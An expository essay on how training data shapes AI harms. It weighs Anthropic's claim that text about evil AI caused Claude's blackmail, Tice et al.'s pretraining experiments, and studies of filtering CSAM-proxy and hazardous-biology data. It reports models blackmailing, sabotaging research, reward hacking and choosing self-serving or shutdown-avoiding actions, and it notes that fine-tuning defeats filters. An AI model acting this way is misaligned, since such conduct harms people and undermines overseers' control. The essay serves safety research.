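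*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment linked to reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by exploiting flaws in a task. Standard alignment training then made the model behave safely on chat-like prompts, but it remained misaligned on agentic tasks. A model that misbehaves only when it has tools could therefore have learned this behavior from post-training rewards as well as from a gap in safety training.

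Another test changed the name of the AI in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that the safety-trained "Claude" character restrains the model and that the model reverts to older expectations outside that role. This supports an influence from pretraining, but because every version featured an AI, the test cannot show whether those expectations come from stories about machines or stories about people.

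The researchers also tried to change the expectations directly. They trained a base model, one that had not yet gone through post-training, on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. They then trained it on ordinary conversations and compared it with a model that had not been trained on the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved less, even though the stories were not about blackmail. With a larger set of documents about the constitution and more positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

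Documents with no blackmail in them changed the models' behaviour in a blackmail scenario. This supports the link, because the effect appeared on a test unrelated to the documents. To ensure that the models could not have read about the scenario, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both of which Anthropic had pretrained before publishing it.

But the experiment changed the amount of text about well-behaved AI. None of the experiments in the main text of either account removed text about evil AI from pretraining or compared models trained on different amounts of it.

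### Why a cure does not identify a cause

A small model of the blackmail result shows what is missing. Let T be the model's overall tendency to blackmail, and write

T = A + H + R − C.

Here A is the push from text about evil AI, H is the push from stories about human blackmailers, R is the push from rewards in post-training, and C is the restraint from documents about a well-behaved AI. Anthropic increased C, and T fell. T would have fallen by the same amount if A had been large and H zero, or the reverse, so researchers have to change A to estimate it.

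The other remedies Kutasov and colleagues tried support the same point. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three tests, including one for blackmail. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations lowered the average only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate dropped to 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such transcripts it dropped to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of conversations in which an assistant gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. In a separate experiment, adding descriptions of tools to the safety tasks also helped, although the tools were of no use in those tasks.

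A fix that reduces a behavior does not show what caused it. Adding advice conversations or tool descriptions to Claude's training data reduced blackmail. Too little good advice and too few tools in the earlier data may both have contributed, but neither resembles the proposed cause, "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

In MacDiarmid's study, misalignment appeared together with reward hacking, but documents in the style of pretraining text eliminated it by breaking the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. Someone who had seen only the effect of those documents might have blamed pretraining alone. It seems more likely that the misalignment depended on both the reward hacking and an association the model had already learned, much as phenylketonuria depends on both genes and diet.

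A fix can still provide some evidence about a cause if researchers compare fixes that differ only in the cause they address. If stories about kind machines reduced blackmail much more than equally long and well-written stories about kind people, that would suggest that the model's expectations about AI were the problem. The baseline in Anthropic's story experiment had no extra documents, so the comparison includes every effect of the additional training. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know what makes the stories work. They think showing good psychological health is important, but they allow that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work.

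### Rival explanations and replies

Critics on online forums soon objected that the research did not support the post on X. They accepted that pretraining shapes how a model behaves, as it almost certainly does for anything as complicated as blackmail. But they disputed the more specific claim that text about evil AI was the cause, and they offered two other explanations that fit the same results.

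One explanation is that Claude behaved like a human character. The scenario contains an affair, a threatened employee and a means of revenge, and a reader of fiction would expect the affair to matter by the end. The model may have learned from many stories how such a plot continues and taken the role of the disgruntled employee. The other explanation is that reinforcement learning gave the model a weak tendency to seek power, and it could infer from its general knowledge that blackmail would work. In either case, training on a large number of stories about well-behaved AI could have overwhelmed the original cause.

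Defenders of Anthropic replied that the critics were confusing why the original model blackmailed people with how best to stop it. Advice conversations may be the strongest remedy even if stories about evil AI were the cause. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the success of the advice data as evidence against Anthropic's claim. The defenders also argued that the effect of the positive stories survived later training, which makes an influence from pretraining more plausible. Some thought that readers had made too much of the post on X, which they saw as an aside about what the researchers believed.

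One reply offered more specific evidence, a report by Anthropic researchers that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world in order to make paperclips. This goal comes from a famous thought experiment about AI, and it is hard to see where else a model would have picked it up. The example is good evidence that writing about AI can influence what a model says about itself. Blackmail can't be traced to writing about AI in the same way, because human characters often resort to it too.

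The critics also complained that the claim shifts blame from the developer, who chose the training data, to novelists and safety researchers. Thubron reports that Elon Musk had joked in reply to Anthropic that the blackmail was the fault of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Who deserves the blame is a separate question from what caused the behaviour, since a developer could be responsible even if the behaviour did come from science fiction.

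The explanations make different predictions, so experiments could tell them apart.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Text about evil AI | Removing only that text from pretraining lowers the blackmail rate |
| Stories about human blackmailers | The model blackmails as readily when it plays a human employee facing dismissal |
| Rewards in post-training | The rate rises during post-training and falls if developers drop the tasks responsible |
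| A contrived scenario | The rate falls when the affair is one unremarkable detail among many emails |

More than one of these could be true. Testing the human role would take only a new prompt. Testing the prediction about evil-AI text would require pretraining a model again, although researchers could first train an existing base model further on such text and compare the effect with that of an equal amount of text about human blackmailers.

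### The nearest controlled experiment

Tice and colleagues did vary what a model reads about AI during pretraining, in a study that first appeared in January 2026, four months before Anthropic's post. They compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on a different corpus. The first corpus was ordinary web text, and the second was the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two combined the unfiltered text with artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations in one corpus and behaving well in them in the other.

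The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with a choice between two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The misaligned action always offers some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding a shutdown. For 2,671 of the scenarios, which were based on articles and similar sources, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations. They held out the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks, and generated no documents for them. The models chose the misaligned action at the following rates.

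| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, and the effect was nearly as large on the held-out questions, so the model had learned more than the right answers to particular scenarios. It also scored somewhat lower on several tests of general ability, but poor ability cannot explain its choices, because a model that did not understand the questions would choose at random and be misaligned 50% of the time.

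The unfiltered model's 45% is close to that 50%, so the model had almost no preference between the two actions. The aligned documents gave it a strong one. The 45% does not mean that the model would do something harmful in nearly half of all real situations.

The evidence about misaligned AI, which is closer to Anthropic's claim, is much weaker. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the matching questions but left it at 40% on the held-out ones. The model may have learned how the AI acts in the situations it had read about without becoming more misaligned in general. The researchers trained only one model on each corpus, so the 6-point rise might also be a chance difference between training runs. Their error bars don't capture this because they only measure variation across eight phrasings of the prompts.

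The drop to 9% is unlikely to be due to chance. Misaligned choices also fell when the researchers added the aligned documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage at the end. These models shared a pretraining run with the baseline, so they are not fully independent repeats, but they show that the effect did not depend on one lucky run trained from scratch.

Filtering comes closest to the test missing from Anthropic's research, and it lowered the rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filter used a list of blocked terms, so it removed discussion of AI in general, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. It removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including harmless ones, and the researchers replaced them with repeats of documents that had passed the filter. The drop is therefore the effect of removing most mentions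 of AI. To isolate the effect of portraying AI as evil, the researchers would need to compare removing only the negative portrayals with removing an equal amount of neutral writing about AI.

The filtered model still chose the misaligned action in 31% and 22% of cases. Negative text may contribute to such choices, but they do not depend on it entirely unless the filter missed much of it.

### How post-training reversed the order

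Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, and the benefit of the aligned documents persisted. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data.

Before post-training, the model trained on the misaligned documents was the worst on the matching questions. Afterwards it was better than the unfiltered model, with or without the instruction. The researchers suggest that a model exposed early to bad behaviour represents it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. When they added the misaligned documents late in training instead, the harmful effect persisted after post-training.

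Both results come from the same documents, so whether text about misaligned AI makes models worse depends on when the model trains on it and when the model is tested. Anthropic's claim is about a finished model that had trained on stories about evil AI throughout pretraining. The closest match in this experiment ended up better behaved than the unfiltered model. The effect in a base model therefore may not survive in the finished one, though this does not refute Anthropic's claim, because Anthropic's post-training was different and far more extensive.

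### Carrying a result over to another model

The experiment differs from Claude in several other ways. The small models answered two-option questions and could not have managed an email account. Tice and colleagues note that their test measures inclinations rather than the ability to act on them. Their post-training used no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse by users, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than with an AI pursuing its own goals. They cite evidence that pretraining has more influence as the model and corpus grow, but say nobody knows how scale would change the effect of interventions like theirs.

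The cleanest evidence about pretraining tends to come from the models that least resemble those in public use, because a direct test on a large model would take a great deal of compute. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the share of misaligned data in pretraining, but it used small models in an artificial world. For tasks that were harder to learn, the effects of narrow bad fine-tuning seemed to spread to other areas only if pretraining had included misaligned data. The paper describes the same experiment on natural language as computationally prohibitive.

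Evidence from small models is more persuasive if the effect stays constant over a range of model sizes. The number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed stayed about the same up to 13 billion parameters, so it might well hold at 20 billion, but this is less certain for a model a hundred times larger. Friedrich and colleagues compared only two sizes, which shows that the effect is not limited to the smaller model but cannot establish a trend.

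Emergent misalignment shows the risk of generalising from one model. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models, and it appeared consistently in only two. Someone who had tested only one of the other ten might have dismissed the original finding.

Comparing training stages also requires a test that works at each stage. A base model continues text and may not answer a question as an assistant would, so its behaviour could seem to change after post-training only because it has learned to answer. To avoid this, Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power and self-preservation, which both base and post-trained models can complete.

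If no such evidence is available, the claim should name the model and training stage that researchers tested. For example, "Documents about well-behaved AI made a 6.9-billion-parameter model choose fewer misaligned actions, before and after post-training" is well supported. The same claim about Claude would be a prediction.

### Seventeen released image models

Comparisons of finished products cover the models people use, but those models differ in more than their training data. For example, Friedrich and colleagues compared 17 image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe outputs rose by about 6 percentage points a year. The correlation between the models' order of release and their order by unsafe output was 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If release date were unrelated to unsafe output, a correlation that strong would occur about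 1.5% of the time.

The low probability makes chance a poor explanation for the trend, but it doesn't show which of the many changes between 2022 and 2026 was responsible. A more realistic model may draw an unsafe scene that an older one would have turned into a blur. A company that tries to prevent only illegal images can meet its own standard and still do badly on a test that counts weapons and nudity.

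The controlled experiment gives reason to doubt that contamination explains most of the rise. At 6 points a year, the rise over the whole period would be about 20 points. In the fitted dose–response curve for the same test prompts, contamination adds at most 10.6 points. If the curve applied to the released models, contamination could account for little more than half of the rise, even if the data had gone from clean to thoroughly contaminated. The curve may not apply to those models, since it comes from one architecture trained on synthetic images.

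The pattern across types of unsafe image also differs between the experiment and the released models. Hate and self-harm rose most steeply across the released models, although they showed no consistent response to contamination in the experiment. Nudity stayed flat across the released models. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that providers filter nudity and neglect the other categories, which could explain why nudity did not rise. But more contamination would not easily explain a steep rise in categories that barely responded to it in the experiment.

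Publishing the contamination rate of each training set would help, though with only 17 models it would still be hard to separate the effect of the data from that of everything else that changed over the same years. A better test would be to train an older and a newer architecture on both an older and a newer dataset. If the newer dataset raised the unsafe share in both architectures, the data would be at least part of the cause.

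### Five links graded

Some links may remain only proposed for a long time because the decisive experiment is illegal, as with abuse images. Text about hazardous biology is easier to study because a developer can lawfully filter it out and test the model's knowledge of the subject. Tice and colleagues cite two studies, including *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in which filtering the data before pretraining left models without knowledge of targeted technical subjects.

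| Link | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe training images and unsafe output | Established for adversarial prompts in one model family | Friedrich and colleagues changed only the share of flagged images, and repeated training runs gave the same result |
| Abuse images in LAION-5B and what image models can produce | Proposed | Thiel's audit confirmed that the images were in the index, but a model might combine adult pornography with ordinary pictures of children |
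| Narrow bad fine-tuning and broad misalignment | Established for GPT-4o and some other models | Matched controls ruled out the simplest rivals, and Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect, though not in most of the open models they tried |
| Text about evil AI and Claude's blackmail | Proposed | Anthropic added text about good AI without testing the removal of text about evil AI, and other explanations fit the results |
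| Hazardous biology text and hazardous knowledge | Established for the kinds of model tested | Filtering the text before pretraining removed much of the knowledge, in more than one study |

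## Testing whether filtering the data removes the harm

A developer who filters a corpus usually wants to claim that the finished model cannot produce the harm, or can do so only with great effort. A change in the model's behaviour is not enough to support that claim. Two studies have tested it by training models from scratch. In one, filtering children out of an image corpus made a test image only slightly harder to obtain. But in the other, language models trained on a corpus with hazardous biology filtered out still lacked much of that knowledge after considerable further training.

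### How harm survives a filter

Detectors miss some harmful items, and in a corpus of billions they can miss millions. According to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed images with a high score for explicit content from the training data, but other researchers later found that the models could still generate explicit content. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) treats filtering as failing when the detector finds only half of the harmful examples.

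A model can also combine harmless concepts into a harmful one. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained image generators on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, with no picture showing both. Given enough examples of each, the models could generate blonde people in glasses. Language models may do something similar with facts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that these models can infer general knowledge from scattered pieces, but leave open whether dangerous abilities could emerge from text that a filter has approved.

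Pretrained components are a third source of residual harm. Developers of image generators often train only the image-generating network from scratch and reuse a text encoder and an autoencoder, which converts images to and from a compressed form. Filtering the new corpus does not change what these reused components learned from other data. Missed items, combined concepts and the text encoder could each account for part of the 16.6% residual harm rate that Friedrich and colleagues measured.

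Finally, after pretraining, a model can still acquire what the filter removed. Someone may fine-tune it on the missing material, or a user or search tool may put that material into the prompt.

### Why the test used children wearing glasses

Child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content. The aim is to stop a model from combining the two, which removing abuse images alone would not do. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow these recommendations. Creţu and colleagues tested whether this approach works. Koltermann (2026) reports in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* that Creţu presented the results at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

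The direct test of filtering is to try to generate abuse images with a model trained on the filtered data. Kale and colleagues explain that US law forbids anyone outside law enforcement from intentionally generating such images, even to check whether a model is safe. Hotlines may hold the images as evidence but may not test whether models can generate them. Police may run these tests, but they often lack the money or expertise.

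Creţu and colleagues therefore used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for abuse images. This combines a concept that the filter removes (children) with one that remains in the data (glasses), and glasses can make it harder to judge whether the person is a child. However, sexual content is more complex than glasses, and the test covers only images with faces. The experiment is direct evidence about filtering out one of two combined concepts, but applying it to abuse images requires an assumption that the researchers could not lawfully check.

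### What the detectors missed

The researchers first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned images. These included word lists for searching captions, language models that read the captions, programs that estimate age from faces, and models that answer questions about a picture. They checked the methods against two hand-labelled samples, one of 10,000 images and one of 2,000.

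On the larger sample, the best method that used only captions found 58.8% of the images with children, and the best that used only pictures found 87.9%. A method that used both found 93.9%, the highest share on either sample, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children.

The same method found only 87.3% of the 237 images of children in the other sample. A different combination found 92.4%, but labelling the full dataset with it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days, so the researchers kept the first method. Because the sample was so small, the 87.3% figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The estimate of 519,000 missed children in the full dataset could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 350,000 to 700,000.

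### Counting the attempts

Creţu and colleagues measured the filter's effect by training image generators on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets. The models in each filtered-unfiltered pair had the same starting parameters, settings, order of data and random noise. Human raters then judged whether each generated image showed a child wearing glasses. An attempt counted as successful if the rater was at least slightly confident that the image showed this.

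Let r now stand for the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. The measure of difficulty is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α,

where α is the required chance of at least one success. At α = 95%, a success rate of 25% gives 11 attempts and a rate of 1% gives 299. The choice of α matters too, since at a rate of 25% only three attempts are needed for a better than even chance.

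| | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Recall of the filter | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Estimated images of children left | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts with the researchers' own prompts | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts with automatically improved prompts | 9 | 7 |
| Attempts after fine-tuning | One more than the unfiltered model | Same as the unfiltered model |

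The researchers take the lower counts for the larger dataset as a sign that filtering will protect even less in commercial models, which train on billions of images. This is plausible, but the datasets differ in more than size. The filter missed a larger share of the children in the larger dataset, and images of children made up about 2.1% of that dataset after filtering, compared with 0.6% of the smaller one. A larger dataset with the same share of children left after filtering would better test the effect of size.

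Koltermann estimates that filtering increases the number of attempts needed by up to about 10. If the unfiltered model needed two attempts and the filtered one 12, the success rate fell from at least 78% to about 23%. That is a large effect of training data on behaviour, and it appeared in both datasets. However, it delays someone trying to misuse the model by only a few minutes. Creţu told Koltermann that filtering makes such images "harder to generate, but not hard enough to stop a determined user".

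A developer could instead set a target in years. Creţu and colleagues give the example of a model that should withstand attempts for 20 years. If making and checking an image takes 10 seconds, 20 years allows 63 million attempts, so the success rate would have to be below about 1 in 21 million. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate would take about 63 million test images with no successes.

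### Why the count covers only the strategies tested

The success rate r depends on both the model and how someone uses it. Automatically improving the prompts lowered the count from 12 to 9 on the smaller dataset, and a better method might lower it further. Nobody can try every prompt with every random starting point, and no current theory puts a limit on what the untested ones would produce.

This test therefore gives stronger evidence when a filter fails than when it seems to work. One strategy needed twelve attempts to produce the image, which shows that the filter does not prevent it. If every strategy had needed a million attempts, the researchers could have concluded only that those strategies work badly.

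The number of attempts needed also depends on what counts as a success. Raters judged the children in the filtered models' successful images to be about 15 on average, compared with about 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models. If only images of young children had counted, the filtered models would have needed more attempts. A claim about such a filter should therefore state the age range as well as the number of attempts.

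### Further training and a perfect filter

Fine-tuning the filtered models on pictures of children removed nearly all the extra difficulty, but the children in the successful images still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models. Filtering made no significant difference when the researchers adapted models to depict a particular child. That test involved only three children, with ten images of each per model, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

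Creţu and colleagues tested whether a filter that missed nothing would have held up better by choosing something that could not have been in an existing model's training data. Sprigatito is a catlike Pokémon character that appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The researchers could not get the model to generate it from its name or from 20 written descriptions. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 test images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

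The name contains "gatito", Spanish for a small cat, which the text encoder may have recognised. When the researchers scrambled the name, the fine-tuned model could draw the character but not reliably add glasses. Further training also solved this problem, with 85 successes in 100. The initial difficulty suggests that a component trained on other data had been helping.

A perfect filter may work against people who can only send prompts, though this evidence comes from one cartoon character and a small set of prompts. It did not work against people who can train the model. For an open-weight model, that group includes anyone with a suitable computer and pictures of the subject that was filtered out.

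### The cost to harmless images

Pictures of children also show parents, toys and playgrounds. To see what else the filter had affected, the researchers asked each model for 50 images of a woman, a mother and a playground. Filtering the larger dataset made the model worse at drawing playgrounds. Every picture in that dataset contained a face, so most of its playgrounds probably had children in them. The smaller dataset had many pictures without people, and filtering it did not make the model worse at drawing playgrounds.

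On both datasets, the models trained on filtered data generated mothers who looked older. On the larger dataset, women and mothers also appeared more often as paintings or other stylised images. A standard measure of image quality changed significantly in only two cases, so a developer who checked only that measure could have missed these shifts.

Some of the damage might have come from the detector's false hits, so the researchers trained more models using filters that wrongly flagged far fewer images. Models trained on the larger dataset no longer made mothers look older or women look more stylised. Those trained on the smaller one had new problems, including fewer recognisable playgrounds, so a more precise filter was not enough to avoid side effects. The makers of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, tried the more drastic step of removing all images of people, and could not get their filtered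 model to draw people at all.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens and midtrained it on 50 billion. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology, or 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. A weaker filter used a classifier to review the flagged midtraining documents and removed only 5.0% of them. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

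O'Brien and colleagues deliberately used a broad filter, which removed a lot of harmless biology. In the image experiment, by contrast, the detector missed a known share of the children even though it also removed many harmless items. O'Brien and colleagues needed to find only enough hazardous documents to keep the model from learning the subject.

The researchers measured knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this test, where random guessing would score 25%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, leaving 868. In a second test of 1,076 questions, the model assessed each answer separately so that it could not compare the options.

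On the first test, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts how a model processes harmful material internally. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss of ability outside biology, and running the filter took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

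### Relearning

In a more demanding test, O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the knowledge would return when they fine-tuned the models on text about the removed subjects for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models that relied on post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

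The researchers do not consider 10,000 steps a large number in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble obtaining good training data. The question set and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, but it is unknown how much an attacker would have to spend. As with the number of attempts in the image study, the result covers only the attacks that the researchers tried, and a better attack might succeed sooner.

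How much relearning a model needs also depends on the outcome measured. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters. Their largest filtered model needed 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as much text. The two results are compatible because a model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, well before it can answer questions about their content. The subjects, filters and model sizes also differed.

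Besides filtering, Glarou and Jaggi trained the model at regular intervals during pretraining to become worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. This raised the amount of fine-tuning needed about 20-fold, to 2.1 million tokens, with little change in how well the model predicted other text. The result suggests that developers can do more during pretraining than filter the data.

### Information supplied in the prompt

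A model trained without hazardous knowledge may still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested each model with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models performed well when given the summary. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the summary, so the two methods protected against different attacks. No model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

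The study therefore supports the claim that filtering keeps hazardous facts out of a model's memory, but not the claim that the model can never help with hazardous biology. How much this matters depends on the user. As the researchers point out, someone who already has the right passage could read it without a model. But a model that explains difficult passages or combines several could still provide help that the question set does not measure.

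The limitation could even be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could give vetted scientists access to a database of sensitive biology and withhold it from everyone else.

### Why filtering may work for knowledge but not conduct

Filtering toxic text has been less successful. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies of models that were trained on text with toxic or otherwise harmful content filtered out, and then given safety training. These models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text. Both papers suggest that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

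O'Brien and colleagues propose that this applies to propensities, such as a tendency to write insults or comply with harmful requests, but not to scientific knowledge. A model can learn to be rude from many kinds of text and doesn't need precise information to do it. Learning a laboratory technique does require precise information, which appears in only a small part of the corpus, so removing that part could prevent the model from learning the technique.

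Experiments on medical knowledge fit this proposal. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had removed either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens within documents. With the tokens removed, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the compute to about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, which gives some reason to expect filtering to work in larger models too.

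Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse medical questions. The model trained without medical tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A model may not need to know a subject to refuse questions about it, but how developers filter the subject affects whether the model learns to refuse the right ones.

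Other results are harder to explain. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, list niche scientific topics among the cases where filtering has not produced lasting protection. These topics consist of precise facts that presumably appear in few documents, so filtering should have worked if the proposal were right. Perhaps models can infer such facts from the rest of the field. The image experiment also fits the proposal poorly, because what a child looks like is knowledge, yet fine-tuning quickly restored it. This is probably because a single visual concept takes much less training to learn than thousands of separate facts.

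So far, the contrast between knowledge and propensities comes mostly from separate studies with different models, filters and tests. A direct test would train three models on versions of the same corpus: one without a body of facts, one without a type of toxic conduct, and one with random text removed. Each version would lose the same share of tokens. All three models would then receive the same post-training and the same amount of fine-tuning on the removed material, with several training runs for each. If the proposal is right, the conduct should return much sooner than the facts.

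Rarity could explain even that result, since toxic conduct is common in web text and specialised facts are rare. Researchers could test this by adding to the corpus a rare type of conduct, shown in only a few hundred invented documents, and a set of invented facts repeated throughout. If rarity explains the result, filtering should remove the rare conduct more easily than the widespread facts.

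## Testing whether later safeguards are enough

Developers who find filtering too expensive or too weak often rely on later safeguards, such as refusal training and output filters. Some then argue that what the corpus contains does not matter, because the safeguards stop any harm the data would have caused. This is a sufficiency claim, meaning a claim that particular safeguards keep a particular harm below a stated level for particular users and forms of access. A low rate of harmful answers in a safeguard test is only part of the evidence for such a claim, because two models can do equally well on the test and then behave very differently after a little further training.

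### Writing out the claim

A complete sufficiency claim has six parts. The example in this table is invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | Answers that encourage self-harm |
| Level | Fewer than 2.5% of answers to a stated set of adversarial prompts |
| Users | Members of the public, including people who try to get round the safeguards |
| Form of access | Prompts sent to a hosted chatbot, with no fine-tuning |
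| Data | A web corpus that the developer did not filter for self-harm |
| Safeguards | Refusal training and a filter on outputs |

If the claim doesn't state a level, no result could prove it wrong. The form of access matters because anyone who has a model's weights (its parameters) can run it without the output filter. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have used such services to elicit harmful behaviour. A claim about a "hosted" model is therefore too vague unless it also rules out fine-tuning.

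Developers seldom mention the training data. But if a company trains its next model on a new corpus and adds the same safeguards, the old test results do not show whether those safeguards are enough for the new model.

### What a good test score leaves open

A safeguard test contains prompts from categories that somebody thought to include. Let s₁ be the share of real prompts that fall into the first category and h₁ the share of those prompts that get a harmful answer, and so on for the other categories. The overall rate of harmful answers is

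R = s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + s₃h₃ + …

The test estimates h only for the categories it covers. Suppose 99.5% of prompts fall into tested categories, where 0.1% of answers are harmful. The other 0.5% concern a subject nobody tested, and 40% of those answers are harmful. The overall rate is then 0.3%, three times the tested rate, and two thirds of the harmful answers come from the untested subject.

An uninspected corpus could easily contain a subject that neither the refusal training nor the tests cover. For example, a model might have learned from a forum that promotes extreme dieting, when neither safeguard deals with diets.

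Even in the tested categories, safeguards may suppress a behaviour without removing what the model learned. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found in *RealToxicityPrompts* that further training on selected text made language models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but some prompts could still elicit it. They asked whether a model can ever fully "forget" toxic pretraining data.

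Four kinds of evidence about the dataset would help to close these gaps:

1. An inventory of the corpus, with an upper bound on the harmful material in each category.
2. A match between the inventory and the safeguard tests.
3. A comparison of models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, each with and without safeguards.
4. A repeat of the comparison after ordinary further training.

### An inventory with upper bounds

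*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that anyone who releases a pretraining dataset should publish a "Data Safety Report Card" with it. The card shows how a sample of the text is distributed over safety scores from 0 (safest) to 5, and how many times phrases from 14 categories of harm occur per million tokens.

This is a good starting point because it separates the categories, but a phrase count misses harmful text that uses other words. The scores contain errors too. One language model tested as a scorer gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and exposure to radiation.

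To get an upper bound for each category, people have to read a random sample. If they find nothing harmful in n documents, the rule of three gives a bound of 3/n for a single category. An inventory makes many such statements at once, however, which increases the chance that at least one is wrong. For 95% confidence in all the bounds together, with K categories that are all absent from the sample, each bound should be

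ln(K / 0.05) / n.

With 14 categories, the upper bound on each category's share of the corpus is about 5.6/n, where n is the number of documents sampled. If 30,000 sampled documents are all clean, each category could still make up to 0.019% of the corpus, or about 190,000 documents in a billion.

Readers should also record harmful documents that fit none of the categories. This gives an upper bound on how common unanticipated kinds of harm are, provided that the readers recognise them. The sample cannot rule out small amounts of dangerous material. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 250 documents, far too few for a sample of this size to detect.

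### Matching the inventory to the tests

The developer can then set the inventory beside the safeguard tests. Here is an invented example.

| Category | Upper bound in the corpus | Test prompts | Does the claim cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 2% | 3,000 | Yes |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 2,000, all in English | Only in English |
| Extreme dieting | 0.1% | None | No |
| Harmful, but in no listed category | 0.02% | None | No |

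The developer could write new tests for dieting and for self-harm in other languages, or leave those topics out of its claim. A low bound doesn't justify dropping an existing test, because a model can combine harmless material into something harmful.

### Comparing data and safeguards together

The next step is to pretrain one model on the unfiltered corpus and another on the filtered one, then test each with and without the safeguards. This two-by-two comparison needs only two pretraining runs, because developers can add the safeguards to a copy of each model. More runs on each corpus would show how much the results vary by chance.

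Ordinary further training means fine-tuning on harmless data for a normal purpose, such as answering questions about a company's products. Both models should receive the same fine-tuning. The following rates of harmful answers are invented.

| | Unfiltered data | Filtered data | Reduction from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| With safeguards | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.1 points |
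| With safeguards, after further training | 14% | 9% | 5 points |

Without safeguards, filtering lowers the rate by 8 points, so the data clearly affect the model. With safeguards, the difference almost disappears. The amount by which the safeguards shrink the effect of filtering is

(20 − 12) − (2.0 − 1.9) = 7.9 points.

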